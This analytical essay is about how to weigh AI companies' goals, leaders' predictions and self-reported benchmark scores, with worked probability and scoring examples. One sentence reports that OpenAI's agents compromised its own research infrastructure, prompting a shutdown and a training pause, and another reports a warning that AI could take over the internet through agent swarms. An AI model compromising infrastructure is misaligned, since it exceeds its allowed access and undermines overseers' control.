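OpenAI also did the grading, and its September success rates counted only tasks whose outcome its AI classifier could determine. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If failed attempts tend to leave unclear results, the true rate will be closer to 40%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks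 finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

The October 2025 description had also included a significant speedup of human research. In September OpenAI gave no measurement of that speedup. It said its usage figures were consistent with an impression "many of us have internally" that agents were meaningfully accelerating progress, but warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with those figures.

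An internal poll provides evidence in OpenAI's favour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. This suggests the model is more capable than an intern, but the choice was hypothetical and the respondents worked for the company that made the model.

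OpenAI has probably met its goal as worded in September. It remains unproven that its agents can reliably take on a project of several days, as many people would expect of a research intern. The announcement is only weak evidence that they can. If OpenAI had a 95% chance of declaring success by the deadline with agents that were reliable at such projects, and a 60% chance with agents that managed them only sometimes, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6. The announcement would have been much stronger evidence if OpenAI had fixed a task sample, a pass mark and an outside grader in October 2025.

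The same latitude will matter more in 2028. OpenAI could meet the June wording while people still choose every research direction, but it could not meet the October 2025 wording that way. Pachocki said in 2026 that agents could finish experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but that he would not let them "take the reins and design the whole thing" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*).

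Who comes up with the ideas is worth watching. OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the ideas they named as central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that some of these researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

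### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic published something closer to a forecast. In March 2025 it sent the US government recommendations for an AI action plan. In a blog post about them, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and in the submission itself it wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the post, it attributed the prediction to an essay by Amodei, its chief executive, but he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

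Greenblatt compares these versions in his post for Redwood Research. "Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" is compatible with 25% or less. Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic wrote that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt reads that as a probability of perhaps 80%. Because Anthropic gave no number for early 2027, he assumes it meant about 50%.

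By "powerful AI" Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. To make this testable, Greenblatt lists three things such a system should be able to do:

- carry out all or nearly all AI research and development without human help;
- do nearly all the remote research work of any given company or laboratory, in most scientific fields;
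- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

With two probabilities for the same event, a forecaster can work out in advance how much each outcome should change their trust in either forecast. Suppose someone in November 2025 trusted Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% equally. If powerful AI arrives on time, their trust in Anthropic's view should rise from 50% to 89%, because Anthropic gave that outcome about eight times the probability Greenblatt did. If it doesn't, their trust in Greenblatt's view should rise from 50% to 65%, because he gave that outcome only 1.9 times the probability Anthropic did (0.94 against 0.5). A miss would therefore be weaker evidence against Anthropic than a hit would be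 in its favour, which is why Greenblatt warns against updating too hard on the miss alone.

Waiting until July 2027 is also slow, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen before then. He started from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI reaches a similar level in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had it in June 2025, 27 months before that point. Anthropic's date was only 17 months after October 2025, so he compressed the schedule to about 60% of its length.

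| Month | What should be true inside AI companies if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive and completes most tasks that would take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as productive, and AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as productive, and AI completes most tasks that would take many months |
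| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research and development |

Greenblatt set these checkpoints, and Anthropic never endorsed them. The closest public figures are OpenAI's success rates, which also cover real work inside an AI company and group tasks by how long a person would need. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On Greenblatt's schedule, AI should have been completing most day-long tasks since March. OpenAI's result was somewhat below even his own expectation that AI would typically manage tasks of nearly a day by the end of 2026.

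The comparison is inexact because Greenblatt meant a random sample of engineering tasks, while OpenAI counted whatever tasks researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI warned that changes in what they chose may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI is also a different company. But these differences are unlikely to account for a gap between a few hours and many months.

Greenblatt's fivefold figure in the table is for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's estimate, mentioned earlier, that AI was speeding up its progress by 1.5 times or more measures something broader. Greenblatt thinks that engineers who work 10 times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because research has other bottlenecks. By that conversion, a 1.5-fold speedup in progress could go with a very large speedup in engineering, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that the company is far behind schedule.

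Greenblatt's 6% also needs care, because he gave it in November 2025 and based it mainly on past trends. METR's study of Anthropic has since found faster progress than he expected. His other argument, that one to four years might separate automated engineering from powerful AI, doesn't depend on those trends. He would have put only about 15% on powerful AI by early 2027 even if the June 2026 checkpoint had been met in full.

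Anthropic's expected date for powerful AI now appears to be later. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the regularities by which more computing power yields more capable models, continue for "only a year or two longer", which puts it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In March 2025, Anthropic expected it in about 22 months. Fifteen months later, the middle of the new range was about 18 months away, so the expected wait had shortened by only about four months. The comparison is rough because the newer statement is conditional and the older one was not.

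More recent statements with shorter timelines concern other capabilities, so they neither confirm nor replace the forecast for early 2027. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to take over the internet by directing a swarm of agents, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A system might do that without being able to do most white-collar jobs. Anthropic also warned in 2026 that AI able to build its own successors, which does not exist yet, could arrive before people are ready for it, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

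### From one date to a range of dates

A forecaster who knows only a company's target date can start with how such plans usually turn out. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 49 days.

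The students had missed deadlines before, but they tended to think about the steps ahead and treat past delays as special cases. When the researchers made them connect their past experience to the current task, their predictions became more realistic. *Reference-class forecasting* turns this into a procedure. The forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects and applies the spread of their overruns to the new plan before considering its details.

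The UK Treasury does a version of this for public spending. Its guidance on optimism bias draws on the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large projects. The Treasury tells officials to add 1% to 4% to the planned duration of a standard building, and 10% to 54% for equipment and development projects, which include software. Officials start from the higher figure and may reduce it as they show they have dealt with the risks. AI research is closest to the development category, where a two-year plan would slip by two to 13 months.

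A single adjusted date still hides most of the uncertainty. Take a two-year target and assume that the ratio of actual to planned time follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. (On such a scale, taking twice the typical time is as likely as taking half of it.) If 30% of projects finish on time and the average project takes 1.64 times as long as planned, roughly as with the theses, the curve gives these results:

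- a 10% chance of finishing within 15 months;
- a 30% chance of finishing within the planned 24 months;
- a 50% chance of finishing within 33 months;
- an 80% chance of finishing within 54 months.

Almost every student finishes a thesis eventually, but a company may abandon a goal or find it impossible. If the forecaster gives that a 15% chance, the probability of success within 24 months falls to about 26%, and success becomes more likely than not at 38 months instead of 33.

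A forecaster learns little from waiting at first. If the goal can't be abandoned and 12 months pass without success, the chance of meeting the deadline falls only from 30% to 27%, because hardly anyone expected success that early. Intermediate checkpoints like Greenblatt's are much more informative because a company on course for its target should already have passed some of them.

### How AI targets differ from theses and buildings

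Theses and bridges have fairly fixed standards, but AI companies define their goals loosely enough that they can meet a deadline by counting a lesser result as success. OpenAI's descriptions of its automated researcher, for example, already range from full autonomy to work in tandem with people. Estimates based on construction overruns will therefore give too late a date for when a company will declare success, even if they are right about when it will achieve the goal as people first understood it.

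AI companies also sometimes reach goals early. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader questioned forecasts of AGI by 2027 because Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of only $34.5 billion that year. But Hindustan Times puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter. That is $33.1 billion in nine months, nearly the amount expected for all of 2027. Revenue doesn't measure capability, but adding 54% to the time until every date in Anthropic's plans would have put this goal much too late.

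Exponential growth is another reason why delays in AI may differ from those in other projects. If a builder needs four times as much work as planned, and the workforce stays the same size, the job takes four times as long. Suppose instead that the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months, and that automated research needs tasks four times as long as the company assumed. Reaching that length takes two more doublings, or one extra year, whether the original plan was for two years or five. If research needs tasks only a quarter as long, the goal arrives a year early. But this calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate and that AI only needs to complete longer tasks. If agents also need to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, more doublings may not be enough.

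Companies may also have to stop work for reasons their targets don't account for. In July 2026, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, when it restricted Astra over possible hacking abilities, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the decline. A month later, OpenAI still declared the intern goal met on schedule, so interruptions of this size needn't cause an equal delay, although a longer one might.

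A forecaster can deal with these differences by keeping two ranges of dates for each target. The first is for when the company will say it has succeeded. This range should peak around the deadline, because a company that defines and grades its own goal has good reason to announce success then, as OpenAI did in September 2026. The second is for when a system will meet a definition that the forecaster wrote down in advance. The company's deadline is no reason for this range to peak there, and the forecaster should adjust it based on measured success rates and who is supplying the research ideas, giving little weight to whether the company has announced success.

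## How leaders' past predictions turned out

Before relying on an AI company leader's prediction, a forecaster can check how that person's earlier ones turned out. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Several people have since graded this prediction. Although it had a number and a deadline, they still disagree about whether it came true, mostly because Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

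### The 90% prediction

In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei was asked about jobs and predicted a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", saying "we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He seems to have thought the first prediction more likely than not, but "may" commits him to much less on the second. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

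Amodei then assessed the prediction himself, more than once. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic and several companies it worked with "that is absolutely true". When Benioff asked if he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". The headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* left out this qualification, and the article changed "many teams" to "most teams".

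Ryan Greenblatt reviewed these statements in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after the prediction. He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged code (code that engineers have accepted into the shared codebase) on a minority of teams and "more like 50%" across the company. He relied only on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, so the 50% figure is an informed guess.

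Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Amodei had already claimed the prediction as a success in Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview from early 2026, saying "It happened at Anthropic" but calling 90% of lines "a very weak criterion".

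### Whose code and which code

The table compares estimates for different bodies of code. The Information got the industry figure by asking Claude to grade Amodei's prediction, and Claude gave it an F. *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) reported Microsoft's figure, which came from its chief executive, Satya Nadella. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cited the GitHub figure from a study in *Science*. Anthropic's January figure comes from its *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, which announced a new feature for business customers.

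| Whose code | Which code | Date of the estimate | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry | Code that reaches production | September 2025 | 20–25% |
| Microsoft | The company's code | Spring 2025 | 20–30% |
| US programmers on GitHub | Functions in the Python language | January 2026 | about 29% |
| Anthropic | Merged code | October 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic | All useful code, including scripts that run once | October 2025 | probably closer to 90% than 50% |
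| Anthropic | Code written "with Claude Code assistance" | January 2026 | 70–90% |
| Anthropic | Merged code | May 2026 | over 80% |

Amodei was talking about jobs in general, so the natural reading is that he meant programmers everywhere, and on that reading he was far off. Greenblatt read the prediction more charitably, as covering only code merged at Anthropic, and still found it probably false. It is roughly right only if the count is limited to Anthropic and includes throwaway scripts, which most people wouldn't consider part of the code an engineer has written.

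Even the count from May 2026 doesn't show whether Claude's share of merged code had reached 90%, or when. Anthropic notes that its tracking misses some of Claude's work, and that the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that other software generated. Suppose Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, people wrote 10, and other tools generated 8. Claude's share of all merged lines would be 82%, but its share of the lines that Claude or people wrote would be 82/92, or 89%.

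AI's share of code can also rise without AI taking over much of what people used to do. As a commenter on a forum copy of *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put it, "The denominator isn't fixed". If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an AI adds 900 lines of tests and charts that nobody would have bothered to write before, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the engineer's work, so its share of lines is weak evidence of productivity.

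Some of Amodei's critics have used that point to grade him on a different prediction from the one he made. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei*, one grader called the forecast "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is not a relevant metric. Line count may be a poor metric, but as another participant replied, it is a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code. A forecaster can decide that a prediction was about something unimportant and still score it as worded.

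Figures that Anthropic's leaders gave in conversation were higher than more careful ones, a pattern that is more useful for judging future forecasts. In October 2025 Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true", while Greenblatt's estimate was 50%. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, while a spokesperson told Nolan it was 70% to 90%. In June Anthropic explained that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, unlike its count of over 80%. (The Decoder used over 90% in its headline and over 80% in its text.) Differences in what people counted explain part of these gaps, but the looser count was higher each time.

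### Scoring a prediction in bits

Calling a prediction right or wrong ignores how confident the forecaster was. A better method compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what actually happened:

bits A gains over B = log₂(A's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for what happened)

A forecaster who gave the outcome twice the probability that a rival did scores one bit more than the rival, and one who gave it four times the probability scores two bits more. The ratio of their probabilities is a likelihood ratio, so readers can also use it to decide how far to shift trust from one forecaster to the other.

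Greenblatt estimated that he gained "a little over 1 bit" on Amodei. Amodei gave no probabilities, so Greenblatt inferred them from the phrase "three to six months". It suggests a median of about 4.5 months, and he took Amodei to be about 65% confident of reaching 90% within six months, which left 35% for a miss. Greenblatt judged that the prediction had missed. He had predicted this but hadn't published a full set of probabilities. If he would have given a miss 80%, his gain is log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Any probability from 70% to 100% gives a gain of between 1 and 1.5 bits.

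A gain of 1.2 bits is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now put 70% on Greenblatt's view of AI progress and 30% on Amodei's. That is a modest shift for such a well-known failed prediction, but bits add up across independent predictions, and ten results like this one would favour Greenblatt by about 4,000 to one.

The score also depends on which code is counted. Amodei gave a 65% chance that the share would reach 90% in time, and Greenblatt gave 20%. If it did reach 90% with throwaway scripts included, Amodei gains 1.7 bits. The definition changes the score by 2.9 bits, more than twice what Greenblatt gained. Forecasters who want to learn from a bet should therefore agree on the definition before they argue about probabilities.

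### Which predictions people remember

Most other predictions by AI leaders are harder to score. According to Nolan, Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which means between July 2026 and January 2027. But around the same time, he told Patel that AI would be able to do "end-to-end coding" in one or two years, which puts the deadline as late as early 2028. The earlier window now looks too soon, if OpenAI's 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks indicates how well AI can do software engineering at other companies.

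In January 2026, after saying that AI wrote all of his own code, Cherny also predicted that "most of the industry will see similar stats in the coming months". The number is clear enough, but "the coming months" has no end date, so he can always say it is too early to judge. Sam Altman's goal of an automated research intern had a deadline, which OpenAI says it met, but he gave no odds, so nobody can score it in bits.

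Amodei's code prediction is well known partly because it had a number and a date that people could check. Leaders who give neither make no predictions that clearly fail, which makes precise forecasters look worse than vague ones. Greenblatt worried that his post would discourage specific predictions and promised to praise chief executives who made them.

People who collect predictions also tend to pick those they expect to fail. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), for example, the blogger revisited a prediction by Amodei that he had marked in his calendar a year earlier because he suspected it would be good for a laugh. He decided that Amodei "wasn't exactly right", but that his only real fault was having put it too simply.

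Suppose a leader makes 20 predictions and 15 come true. If people talk about four of the five misses but only three of the successes, the leader will seem to have been right 43% of the time (three out of seven) rather than 75%.

Leaders have the opposite bias when they describe their own records. In March 2025, Amodei said that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. That may well be true, but he chose which predictions to mention after he knew the results. To avoid both biases, a forecaster has to record every dated prediction when a leader makes it and score all of them.

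### Outside forecasters' mistakes

A leader's wrong predictions are a reason to trust other forecasters only if those forecasters did better. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which gives early results from the institute's 2022 tournament. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The organisers fixed the 172 questions in advance and scored all 38 whose answers are known so far, so nobody could pick out the embarrassing ones afterwards.

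Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The last column gives the experts' gain, in bits, over the superforecasters.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
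| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |

Someone who had given the Olympiad result an even chance would have scored 4.4 bits better than the superforecasters, almost four times Greenblatt's margin over Amodei. By that measure, the superforecasters made a larger mistake about AI than Amodei's famous one.

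The experts' gains in the table add up to 6 bits, or odds of 64 to one in their favour. This total overstates the evidence because the same improvement in language models led to all four results.

The experts' advantage also disappeared when progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median climate expert had expected $3.50, which was further off than the superforecasters' $4.50. Specialists may expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

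Extending the trend has also produced a wrong forecast for AI. In his November 2025 post on powerful AI for Redwood Research, Greenblatt extrapolated METR's time horizons to 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. AI reached the 50% figure almost eight months early. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, and Anthropic quotes METR's estimate for Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours at 50% success.

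METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the model's true horizon might be lower. METR (2026) estimated in March that errors in its figures for how long the tasks take people could justify cutting the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and couldn't rule out a cut of 60%. A 60% cut would reduce 16 hours to 6.4, but if horizons kept doubling every four months, as Anthropic reports, they would still have reached 16 hours by October.

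Greenblatt also thought that SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in software, would probably take another year or more to saturate. Anthropic described it as saturated seven months later. He had been right about Amodei's code prediction but too slow in both of these forecasts. Other outsiders have been too fast. By Greenblatt's estimate, the *AI 2027* scenario was already about four months ahead of reality in October 2025. Relying on independent experts instead of company leaders therefore replaces one set of errors with another.

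### Being wrong about dates and right about direction

The timeline in Amodei's code prediction was too short by an estimated factor of two to just over three. His implied median was 4.5 months, while Greenblatt expected 90% to take nine to 15 months on a reasonable definition. After 14 months, Anthropic's strictest count was over 80%. Multiplying Amodei's Davos forecast of six to twelve months by the same factor moves its midpoint from October 2026 to between July 2027 and July 2028. That overlaps with the one to two years he gave Patel. But the factor comes from a single prediction, so a forecaster should treat it as a first guess and widen the range a good deal.

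Amodei was much more accurate about the direction of change than about its timing. Shortly before he made the prediction in March 2025, Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code, and 14 months later it was writing most of it. A sceptic who dismissed the prediction and expected AI to keep suggesting the occasional line would have been right in September 2025 but badly wrong by May 2026. So it would be a mistake to treat a missed deadline as evidence that the change isn't coming.

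A record on one kind of question is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the results couldn't show whose long-term views to trust. Code share is a short-run question about a task that AI was already doing, so Amodei's score on it shouldn't count for much on a different kind of question, such as whether AI can choose good research problems.

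Amodei told Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". Taken at face value, that is a good record for predicting a major technological change. But an error of one or two years is large for a near-term target, and would be enough to move OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher from March 2028 to 2029 or 2030.

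## Benchmark scores reported by developers

Benchmark scores are easier to check than predictions, because an outsider can often run the same test on the same model within days. Outsiders tend to get slightly lower scores than the developer. The average gap is about 1 point on one well-known multiple-choice test and about 5 points across a broader set of benchmarks. In some well-known disputes the gap was 15 points or more, but those scores came from different versions of the model or different test conditions. So a forecaster should find out how a company got its score before deciding how much to discount it.

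### What can lift a developer's score

A developer's score can exceed an outsider's for at least six reasons, and rerunning the test reveals only some of them.

| What can lift the score | Can an outside rerun detect it? |
|---|---|
| The company tested a different version of the model from the one it released | Yes, if the outsider tests the released version |
| The company's harness suits the model unusually well | Yes, if the outsider uses a common harness |
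| The company used the highest reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model compute for longer | Yes, if the outsider also tries lower settings |
| The company ran the test several times and reported the best run | Only across many scores, because the effect on one score is about as large as the noise |
| The company chose benchmarks that suit the model | No, because each score will hold up |
| The model trained on the questions or answers | No, because the model will do just as well in the rerun |

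The harness matters most on tests where a model works as an agent. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The Chinese developer Minimax reported a 23-point difference on another agent test just from sending requests through its own interface instead of the industry's standard one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, Epoch found no clear effect from rewording the instructions.

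These differences can also make the outsider's score too low. Epoch ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that some companies cut answers short or returned errors, which count as failures. In April 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis raised its overall score for Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Before that change, a reader who compared the score with Meta's own figures could have blamed Meta for Artificial Analysis's mistake.

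Reasoning effort can affect scores as much as the harness does. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low. OpenAI states in its launch post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so they show the model's best performance, and customers who choose a cheaper setting will get weaker performance.

Companies sometimes leave problems out, too. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of trouble with the testing infrastructure. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

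A company can also mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which benchmarks to show. Live in the Future reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek, using benchmarks it selected for its own technical report, put its V4 model about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI, a US government testing centre, chose its benchmarks in advance and put the lag at eight months. Live in the Future concludes that self-reported benchmarks understate China's lag by a factor of four. One model is too little evidence for a general factor, but the example shows how much the choice of benchmarks can change the estimate.

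OpenAI's launch post for Astra has a milder version of this. The opening paragraph gives Astra's scores on three tests, all at or near the maximum. Much further down, a table gives Astra 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index as it then stood, compared with 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Readers have to reach the table to get a fairly balanced picture.

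Averages over many tests don't fully solve the problem. A model that loses to another by 1 point on four tests and wins by 10 points on a fifth leads by 1.2 points on average, even though it loses most of the tests and would fall behind if the fifth were removed. Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked ten public leaderboards for weaknesses like these. The checks were whether the higher-ranked model's lead was large compared with the variation between tasks, whether it won more than 60% of tasks, and whether it would stay ahead after the removal of up to a fifth of them. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the higher-ranked model failed at least one check.

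### Training on test material

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers will do well no matter who runs the test. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows why forecasters worry about this. Epoch disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems from it and owns them. OpenAI also has the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement.

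A holdout set can reveal such training, because a model that had learned the answers to the other problems should do worse on problems whose answers its developer never had. But a holdout set of 50 problems can reveal only a large effect. If a model's true success rate is 40% on both sets, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 6.9 points for its score on the 50 problems and 3.1 points for its score on the other 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

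Companies can also write new questions, as OpenAI did for Astra because it was concerned that training data might have included old software flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. On a new set of 20 flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The lower scores don't measure how much the models had memorised, since the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. But Astra's lead over Sol can't come only from memorising old flaws, because Astra also leads on the new ones.

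### The best of several runs

Models answer slightly differently each time, so a company that runs a benchmark repeatedly and publishes the highest score will overstate the model's ability even if every run was fair. If each run gives the true score plus an error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the size of the overstatement depends on σ.

With two runs, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the average inflation is half the average gap. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the average size of a bell-curve error, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average inflation is therefore ½ × √(2/π) × √2 × σ, which simplifies to σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

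With more runs, the best of k falls below some value only if all k runs do. If one run has probability F of falling below it, all k do so with probability F to the power k. For five runs this probability is one half when F is 0.87, and 87% of a bell curve lies below 1.13σ. The best of five is thus as likely as not to be more than 1.13σ too high. The average is a little higher than this midpoint, because the best run is occasionally very lucky:

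average inflation = σ × ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area below x. For five runs the integral is 1.163, so noise of 2.5 points inflates the score by an average of 2.9 points.

| Number of runs | Average inflation with noise of 2.5 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 4.7 |

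Noise of 2.5 points is realistic for a short test. When Epoch tried different instructions and settings with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch saw similar variation even when it changed nothing. Five runs with noise of 2.5 points would typically spread over 5.8 points. A company that averages four runs before looking at the result halves both the noise and the inflation.

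When a company reports the best of five runs, outsiders can hardly detect the bias in a single score, because an outsider who runs the test once will still match or beat the company's score about one time in six. The bias becomes visible only in an average over many models.

Giving a model several tries per question can raise its score through more than luck. In *majority voting*, the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. On a yes-or-no question that it gets right 60% of the time, a vote over five answers is right 68% of the time. The improvement is real, but it takes five times as much computing. A company can also count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what software does without its source code, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It put the 88.0%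 figure in its results table.

### o3 and Llama 4

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model solved more than about 2%. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said o3 did this with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computation on each problem. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch released its own results on 18 April 2025 for the version of o3 that OpenAI had just launched, which scored about 10%.

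The two tests differed in several ways. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, and notes that OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch on 290. The model also differed. ARC Prize said that every released version of o3 was smaller than the December version it had tested on its own benchmark, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for cost and speed. Nobody has published a test that varies one of these factors at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed to the 15-point gap.

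BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's. The headline figure was a poor guide to the product people could buy four months later, and a forecaster who used the lower bound would have been about right. But the headline figure was useful for forecasting what AI would soon be able to do, since Epoch later measured 38% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the same 290 problems.

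Meta's Llama 4 is a clearer case of a company testing one model and releasing another. LMArena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta promoted a second-place ranking there for Llama 4 Maverick, but the ranked model was an "experimental chat version". The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. The experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons.

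Meta did label the model experimental, and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta's head of generative AI also denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results. The fall of 30 places overstates the difference, since many models on LMArena have almost the same score. On Epoch's index of general capability, the released model ranked 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

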